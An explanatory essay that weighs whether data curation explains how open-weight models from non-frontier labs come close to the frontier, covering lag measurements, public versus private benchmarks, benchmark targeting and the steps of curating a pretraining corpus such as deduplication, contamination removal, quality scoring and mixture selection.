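# Does data curation explain how open-weight AI models from non-frontier labs come close to the frontier?

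## What are open-weight models, and what does data curation mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine its output. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. People and companies that download the weights can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, stay on servers that their makers or partners control, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface.

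The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date, and closed models currently set it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight models about three months behind in early December 2026. That lag is small given that most makers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leaders, and more computing power has been the most reliable way to make a better model.

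Data curation means choosing, cleaning, filtering, weighting, rewriting or generating the data a model trains on. One explanation for how non-frontier labs come close to the frontier is that capability comes mainly from data, which a lab can curate, buy or generate with a stronger model's help, while architectures and training methods mostly recombine published work.

### What a release leaves out

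Newspapers often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build one of the fully open model families, reserves that term in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Meta's Llama and Muse, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight only. Olmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is open source, as are Hugging Face's SmolLM and EleutherAI's Pythia.

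The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has its own test for AI that is more lenient about data. A developer must publish the parameters, the complete training code, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can keep data private if they cannot legally share it, but they must still describe where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. The Initiative justifies this in its notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* by saying that training data differs from source code, since practitioners do not necessarily need the data to modify a trained model.

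Almost nobody near the frontier meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers includes the data recipe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares such a release to a cake without its recipe. The buyer can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. An outsider cannot remove all the Reddit posts from the training data and retrain the model, or check whether the data already contained the answers to a public test. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron as true open source, whereas Lambert places it partway along a spectrum because Nvidia publishes a good amount of the data but not all of it.

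Nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture, so an open-weight release lets anyone compare the design with earlier ones. Most releases don't include the training data. Claims about data therefore rest on what labs choose to write in their technical reports and on experiments by the few projects that publish everything.

### Who makes them

A non-frontier lab is a developer whose best model trails the frontier, whether or not it is short of compute. The best-known examples are Chinese labs, which are short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, uses "compute-poor" for labs with around a tenth of a frontier company's computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports a more drastic estimate, that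 OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, and Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that this shared pool of models helps them innovate close to the frontier despite the shortage.

American start-ups form a newer group. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, and Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in October 2026. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* gives Inkling's size as 975 billion parameters. Non-profits and public bodies, such as Ai2 and a Swiss consortium, work on a smaller scale. The consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released the weights, data and training code. These groups' models are not the closest to the frontier, but outsiders can check their experiments.

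Some rich companies also trail the frontier. Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and tested it on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks, more than any other open-weight model in the comparison, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 80.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Ergo also scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the much poorer Moonshot, on most of the public tests Amazon reports. Money is evidently not enough, although Amazon's total computing power is a poor guide to how much of it went into Ergo.

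In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta calls its October release the most capable American open-weight model to date. By Raschka's measure, Ergo overtook it within weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Meta's model behind the best Chinese open-weight models. Yet he puts the closed models that Meta unveiled a few days before it close to the frontier, and thinks the open one is probably an older Muse model with extra safety training. The distance between an open-weight model and the frontier can thus reflect what a company chose to release as well as what it was able to build.

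### The stages of training

Language models learn from tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model reads a very large corpus and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In data curation, the developer decides which web pages to keep, how to remove duplicates and junk, what proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose to mix, and how often to repeat the best material. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* observes that there is only one internet to draw from, so labs add synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. The essay leaves open how far synthetic data can extend a corpus without hurting performance.

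Mid-training continues the prediction task from pre-training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data, often rich in mathematics and code. Little changes between the two stages except the data.

Post-training comes next and usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and the developer chooses which questions to include, who or what writes the answers, and which answers to discard. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for instance when its program passes a set of automatic checks. The developer supplies the task, the software environment around it and the checker, but no example answer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build such environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models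 in Excel. These environments count as data in the broad sense, and they are expensive. A second Epoch AI essay, on progress in AI software, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related spending, including environments, in the billions of dollars.

Distillation, which can be used at any of these stages, means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In the strict technical sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which requires access to the teacher's internals. Most people now use the word more loosely to mean training on text that the teacher has written, for which an ordinary customer account may be enough. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with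 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the original training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which a lab doesn't have to supply when it distils from somebody else's model.

### Training compute and the compute multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units called FLOP. A standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Many current models use a mixture of experts, an architecture in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. For those, N counts the active parameters only.

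DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is enough to train on about 18 trillion tokens. The pretraining corpus must have been somewhat smaller, since part of the compute went into post-training.

The formula contains no term for data quality, so training a model on a trillion tokens of spam takes as much compute as training it on a trillion tokens of textbooks. Researchers express the benefit of a better method or corpus as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach the same score. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach some test score when trained on an old corpus, but only 10²¹ FLOP when trained on a better one. The better corpus has a multiplier of 4.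 A lab that switches to it can reach the same score with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute as before and do as well as it would have with four times as much on the old corpus.

A multiplier depends on the test used to measure it. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the saving in pretraining compute, according to Epoch AI, was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but multiple orders of magnitude on the mathematics test MATH. A lab that shapes its training data towards the skills that public tests measure, a practice known as benchmark targeting, can get a huge multiplier on those tests and a modest one elsewhere. Some improvements are also scale-dependent, meaning that their multiplier grows with training compute, so a small experiment will understate their value in a large run.

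A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can draw level by finding a corpus with a multiplier of 10, but only if the rival lacks an equally good corpus. Epoch AI treats this as the central condition: an improvement narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the poorer lab more.

### Four explanations, and why they overlap

Four explanations could each account for part of near-frontier performance. The first is that non-frontier labs have assembled very good training data. The second is that they have invented more efficient architectures or training algorithms. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* leans toward this explanation, crediting mixture-of-experts designs and less compute-intensive forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The third is that they have copied stronger closed models through distillation. The fourth is that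 they have more compute than people think, and their models perform about as well as that compute would predict.

Discussions of AI progress often divide it into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers whatever compute does not explain. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects that this label hides the role of data, and proposes counting compute, algorithms and data separately. That is the better scheme, but the three categories overlap. Distilled text is data, but training on it is also a way of copying another model. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a new method, but it doesn't work without a stock of suitable tasks, and Millidge himself describes both it and mid-training as vitally dependent on their datasets. Compute and data overlap too, because labs use compute to test many data mixtures before they find a good one, and rewriting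 a corpus takes compute that 6ND does not count. Epoch AI reports that experiments, rather than final training runs, take most of the compute spending at AI labs, including MiniMax and Zhipu.

Researchers usually separate causes with an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. This works well only when the ingredients act independently. Suppose a new corpus alone has a multiplier of 1.5, a new training method alone has 1.2, and the two together have 6. Removing the corpus from the full recipe cuts the multiplier from 6 to 1.2, a factor of 5. Removing the method cuts it to 1.5, a factor of 4. Multiplying those factors suggests a total gain of 20, but the full recipe delivers only 6. An advocate of either ingredient could therefore cite an accurate figure to claim most of the credit.

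### New paradigm or recombination

Testing the claim that non-frontier labs mostly recombine published work requires a standard for what would refute it. A useful standard is whether a change gives developers a new quantity to scale up, or makes each additional unit of compute improve a model more than it did before. Novelty alone is too low a bar, because nearly every release contains something new. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, meets the standard because its advantage over the older LSTM networks widened as training runs grew. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They also meet the standard, because they let developers increase thinking time. A non-frontier lab would also have to make such a change first to count as the source of a new paradigm.

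Recombination means selecting, tuning and enlarging parts that already exist, and it can still bring worthwhile gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates a multiplier of 2 to 3 for mixture of experts, and less than 1.5 for five smaller changes to architecture and training combined.

Some inventions fall in between, as original components within a paradigm that came from elsewhere. DeepSeek devised a form of attention that needs less memory and a reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, that needs less compute. Epoch AI cites both as signs of great research taste. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an assessment of Moonshot's July 2026 model, makes a similar distinction between two Chinese successes. DeepSeek-R1 came from a lab that moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies after OpenAI had shown they worked, while Kimi K3 came from scaling up areas everyone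 already knew about, including data.

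## How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

A lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model to when the developer published the open-weight model's weights. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the index Raschka uses, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release.

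A lag then grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when Kimi's lag stood at 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, scores 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. The lag also depends on which date is used for a model's release. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, records that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Measured to that day, Kimi's lag was only 52 days.

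Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in time. Kimi leads Ergo by 14 points and 84 days. The best closed model in early December, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368, 31 points above Kimi. Raschka's figures for how far earlier models lagged at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

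### Putting different tests on one scale

No single benchmark, or standard test, stays useful long enough to measure lags over several years. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, since all models that fail every question get the same score, as do all models that answer every question correctly. Models move through that middle range quickly.

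Researchers get round this by combining many tests, often with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its simplest version. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model answers the question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Fitting this formula to a large table of right and wrong answers estimates every ability and difficulty at once. Two models that were never given the same test can still be compared if other models were given both tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis bases its Progress Index, which Raschka uses, on the same theory. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

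In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 ECI points. ECI points have no meaning on their own, but Epoch AI said at the index's launch that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. If that still held in 2026, a gap of 8 points would mean the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

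The four-month figure rests on a lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. Raschka's rule is closer to this stricter test, but he measures each model's lag at release, when it is smallest, whereas Epoch AI averages over every day of the period. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore can't show whether the gap shrank between May and December.

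### Longer lags in cybersecurity

Open-weight models can also be further behind in particular subjects than they are on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag in September was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

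The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range for slightly older models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The lag depended on the task. On 70 short exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its results may slightly understate their abilities.

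A lag of a few months can amount to a large difference in ability if closed models have just jumped ahead. AISI saw two of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautioned that GLM-5.2's short lag did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the most recent closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The American models gained the ability to run any code, the most serious kind of control, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. AISI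 and CAISI had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

### Public tests and private ones

The main reason to doubt these lags is benchmark targeting, which can raise a model's public scores much more than its general ability. Private tests are much harder to target because the developer has never seen the questions. If makers of open-weight models target public tests more than closed labs do, their models should look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones.

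A 2026 analysis measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 usable intervals. The recent lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

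The authors acknowledge weaknesses in the data. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the analysis relied on judgements about whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of these judgements, and the authors overruled some. Many of the older scores came from the developers themselves. Several "private" tests were only partly private, and the clearest leaks favoured closed models. For example, OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems. Such leaks would exaggerate the gap between open and closed models on private tests.

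Hosting can also lower a model's scores on private tests. Testers often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use an outside company that hosts the downloaded weights. Bugs in that company's set-up can make the model slightly worse, and the loss is hard to detect. Artificial Analysis (2026) now publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index that compares the accuracy of the same model across hosts.

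CAISI avoided this difficulty by running the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. It also committed to its list of tests before seeing results. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. Faulty hosting therefore can't account for the whole gap on private tests.

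CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a single model's gap to the frontier can vary widely between tasks. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three public mathematics contests, level with the best closed models. It scored 41.7% on PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on the same test, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

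Targeting may not explain all of that contrast. The mathematics contests were too easy to separate strong models, which all scored 95% or more. ExploitBench is public, yet GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, so a large gap can appear even when the questions aren't secret. Private tests also tend to be newer and harder, and a less capable model will fall further behind on hard tasks whether or not the questions are public.

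OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, shows how far a lag can depend on the choice of test. It came out on 12 September 2024. By Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 matched it 130 days later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, used a different set of reasoning tests and found that open-weight models needed 8.5 months, until DeepSeek released a revised R1. On WeirdML, a private test made of unusual machine-learning problems, open-weight models had still not caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

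Studies also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and report that open-weight models match each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. But this trend rests on only three eras, and the frontier has moved on by the time open-weight models match an era's first closed model. The analysis of 17 benchmarks tracked every threshold and found that the gap is widening, while AISI found that it is narrowing in cybersecurity. The evidence doesn't settle whether open-weight models are catching up in general.

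The private gap complicates the question of data curation, because benchmark targeting is itself a kind of data curation. To the extent that targeting produced the high scores, curation explains why open-weight models look close to the frontier, but their general ability is further behind than those scores suggest.

### Amazon's scores for Ergo and its rivals

Amazon published scores with Ergo for the same models on public and held-out tests, so the two kinds of test can be compared directly. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and took the other scores from independent leaderboards. In the table below, figures are percentages or scores out of 100, and the last two rows are Amazon's own held-out tasks. GPT-5.5 belongs to the previous generation of closed models.

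| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
| ProgramBench | 24.1 | 23.5 | 68.8 | 54.8 | 10.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| Amazon: software engineering | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
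| Amazon: very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, both open-weight models beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's held-out software tasks, they trail by 15 to 27 points. Benchmark targeting might explain this difference, but it doesn't by itself explain the rest of the table. FrontierSWE v2, ProgramBench and Terminal-Bench Science are also public, and on each of them the closed models score roughly twice as high as the better open-weight model, or more. Terminal-Bench Science may be weaker evidence against targeting, because developers need time to target a test and this one, at version 0.1, is probably too new.

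DeepSWE may no longer separate good models from better ones. GPT-5.5 and its successor score within two points of each other on DeepSWE but 25 points apart on Amazon's software tasks. Scores can bunch like this when most of the tasks that models still fail are faulty or extremely hard. Task length also seems to matter. Opus 5.5 scores about three times as high as Ergo on Amazon's very long tasks, a much larger ratio than on Amazon's ordinary software tasks. AISI also found a longer lag on its long simulated attack.

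The table also gives good evidence that open-weight models have made real progress. Kimi and Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on every row, including the held-out tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, so Ergo's lag on Amazon's software tasks is at most about seven months, unless an older closed model that Amazon did not test would have beaten Ergo. That upper limit is longer than Kimi's three-month lag on Raschka's index, but close to the six months that Raschka gives for Ergo.

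Amazon's held-out tasks are still imperfect evidence. Amazon chose them, wrote the scoring rules and ran its competitors' models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. Although Amazon held out the tasks, Ergo may have trained on other material from the same businesses. Ergo beats Kimi on all three held-out tests but loses to it on eight of the nine public ones. Moonshot may have targeted the public tests, or Amazon's tasks may favor Ergo, and the scores fit either explanation. If Amazon's tasks do favor Ergo, they would also help it against Opus 5.5, so Ergo's 20-point deficit to Opus 5.5 on software tasks, if anything, understates the gap.

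### Scores and everyday work

Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open-weight models with similar scores, because benchmarks miss qualities that are hard to measure. He thinks Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American closed labs do, because a reputation for keeping up helps them raise money and attract users. This is an experienced observer's judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it. He was also surprised that the gap did not grow from mid-2025 onwards, given how much more computing power the closed labs have.

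Lambert expects the difference to matter most when people keep bringing a model new problems, as office workers do with an assistant, and least in repetitive automated work. Some demanding users still like open-weight models. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert reports that AI researchers he knows were using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple.

Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Usage data support this claim. Fireworks, one company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Kimi K3 also scores above Claude Fable 5 on the authors' own tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly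 because of the software Anthropic has built around its models. The authors also warn that developers can easily raise public scores by building practice environments that closely mimic the tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the sharpest contrast between test scores and performance in use. Willison reports that at its launch it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. That was above GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both at 53, and below only Opus 5.5 at 58. Agent Arena ranks models on people's long tasks by whether users confirm that the job is done, whether they praise the model or complain, and whether its commands fail. Based on more than 17,500 real sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first there among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to the Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.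 The places above it may include several versions of the same few closed models, so its overall rank could overstate how far behind it is.

Even the test result did not last, and by 4 December Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, since Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions. Raschka used the Progress Index for comparisons over time for this reason.

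### Models that nobody outside can use

All these lags compare public releases. Closed labs also have unreleased models, so Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap. Labs hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and outsiders can seldom tell when a lab first reached a given score.

Cloutier and colleagues give a rough idea of how long labs take to release a model after training it. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, 114 days passed before the public got Fable. Counting from the end of that training would add almost four months to Ergo's six-month lag, minus the time Amazon took to release Ergo after finishing it.

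## How is a pretraining corpus curated?

Marin, an open-development project funded by a non-profit, has published an unusually detailed account of how it curates its pretraining corpus. Its pipeline, Datakit, prepared the data for a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or about 60% of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

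Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, counts 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens in the 152 open datasets that Datakit started from. Recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so these datasets contain roughly enough tokens to train a comparable model. Most of the data comes from Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and an EU language-technology project. The rest comes from many small collections, including scientific papers, library books, mathematics problems with solutions and records of AI agents at work.

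The big datasets come from public archives such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. About 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl (Hall, *There is no posttraining data commons*, 2026). A single two-week crawl collected 2.2 billion pages, which take up 382 tebibytes uncompressed (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). That is around 190 kilobytes a page, far more than the text a visitor reads.

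### Extracting the text

An HTML page mixes its main text with menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers, and an extractor has to separate them. Minhas and Nigam (2026) found in *Pulpie* that this boilerplate makes up about 70% of the blocks on a typical page. Their extractor, a small neural network, labels each block as content or boilerplate. According to their company's figures, cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with this extractor and $159,000 with the leading one, which is barely more accurate. At those prices, cleaning the whole November crawl would cost about $17,000 and $350,000 respectively.

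Developers of most large corpora have used older, rule-based tools to extract text from web pages. They treated these tools as interchangeable because models trained on their output got similar benchmark scores. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compares three of them on Common Crawl and finds that the choice can matter a lot for some types of content. Running several extractors in parallel also gets substantially more text from the same pages. Datakit mostly inherits this step because the pages in the datasets it collects have already been converted to text.

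### Removing duplicates and test answers

Web crawls contain many duplicate pages. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a corpus that researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan built from twelve years of Common Crawl. After extracting the text and keeping only English pages, they had 184.9 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, or 22.4% of them. This step takes little compute because a program just computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint.

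Near-copies are harder to find, because changing one word changes the fingerprint. Comparing every pair is infeasible, since 41 billion documents make nearly 10²¹ pairs. The usual method, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and computes a compact signature from them. The more runs two documents share, the more closely their signatures match. A second technique groups similar signatures, so the program compares only documents in the same group.

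MinHash still misses pages that fill one template with different details, such as a salary calculator for every US state. Li and colleagues found clusters of such pages that ran to hundreds of thousands of documents. They catch them by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and looking for documents whose embeddings are nearly the same. But specialist documents can share so much vocabulary that they look like duplicates when they aren't. The CuraWeb pipeline therefore gives a document penalty points for each close match: 8 for a similarity of at least 0.99, 7 for the band just below, and so on. It removes the document only if the total passes 10, so one very close match is not enough but two are. In the top band, this cut the rate of false positives from 37.5% to 28%.

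Datakit's deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents containing 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of its tokens. This share is much lower than Meituan's because most of Datakit's sources had already been through a similar clean-up. Much of the remaining duplication presumably came from different groups building datasets from the same crawls.

Datakit then removes benchmark answers. It deletes any document that shares a run of 13 consecutive words with a test it checks for, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the total. Some of this contamination comes from careless labelling. Held warns that a dataset's training portion can contain an existing benchmark's test questions. Exact matching misses questions that have been reworded or translated, and the next stage can make the contamination worse. In a paper on the Gaperon models, Godey and colleagues found that neural quality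 filters amplify benchmark contamination. This is probably because a page of exam questions and answers looks like excellent educational text. A lab that uses these filters can therefore raise its public test scores unintentionally.

### Scoring quality and labelling topics

About 23.1 trillion tokens remain in Datakit after these steps, and their quality is very uneven. The oldest way to improve such a collection is to filter it with written rules, such as dropping pages with too few words or too many symbols. Rules written for ordinary prose do badly on technical material. One common rule discards pages with an alphabetic ratio below 0.8, which removes garbled text but also pages full of equations. Li and colleagues lowered that threshold to 0.26, removed five other rules, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules altogether. Their version kept 34.2 billion of 39.1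 billion documents, while the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

Classifiers can detect qualities that rules miss, such as whether an argument makes sense. A developer collects examples of good text and trains a small, fast model to recognise similar text. DCLM, a public dataset and testbed from a large group of universities and companies, used explanations from a popular Reddit forum and answers written for AI assistants as its examples. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a Llama model grade sample pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the grades. Before choosing its examples, the Chinese team behind Ultra-FineWeb briefly trained a nearly finished model on candidate data and checked whether the model's scores rose.

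CuraWeb replaces the single grade with nine, including coherence, completeness, knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 500,000 documents, and those labels were used to train a model with 300 million parameters, small enough to run on billions of pages. In this way, a stronger model's judgement can influence a corpus even if humans wrote all the text in it.

The way CuraWeb combines grades also affects which documents it keeps. For writing quality, it uses the harmonic mean, which a single bad grade lowers sharply. A document graded 9, 9 and 1 has an ordinary average of 6.3 but a harmonic mean of only 2.5. For the value of the content, CuraWeb adds the grades, so a document can be kept for its expertise alone. Models with about 3 billion parameters scored 1.8% higher on average when trained on CuraWeb than on strong public corpora. The gain is modest, but those corpora were already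 carefully filtered.

Datakit sorts documents by quality instead of discarding the weaker ones. A scorer places each document in one of five quality bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. An embedding model then groups the documents into 40 topics without hand-labelled examples. This produces 200 buckets, and the remaining decision is how often to sample from each.

### Choosing the mixture with small training runs

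Developers have to try different data mixtures to find out which works best, because they can't tell from reading the documents. Trying many mixtures at full scale would cost far too much, so they train many small models, called proxy models, on different mixtures and test each model. They then fit a regression that predicts the test result from the mixture, and use it to search for a better mixture.

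Suppose there are only two buckets, mathematics and general web text, and w is the share of mathematics. Three small models trained with w at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 score 40, 48 and 40 on some set of tests. The simplest curve through those points is

score = 33 + 80w − 100w²

The curve peaks at w = 0.4, with a predicted score of 49. None of the three models trained on that mixture, but the developer can check the prediction with one more run. The predicted score falls on either side of the peak because a model trained on little mathematics can't solve the mathematical questions, while one trained on almost nothing else does badly on the rest.

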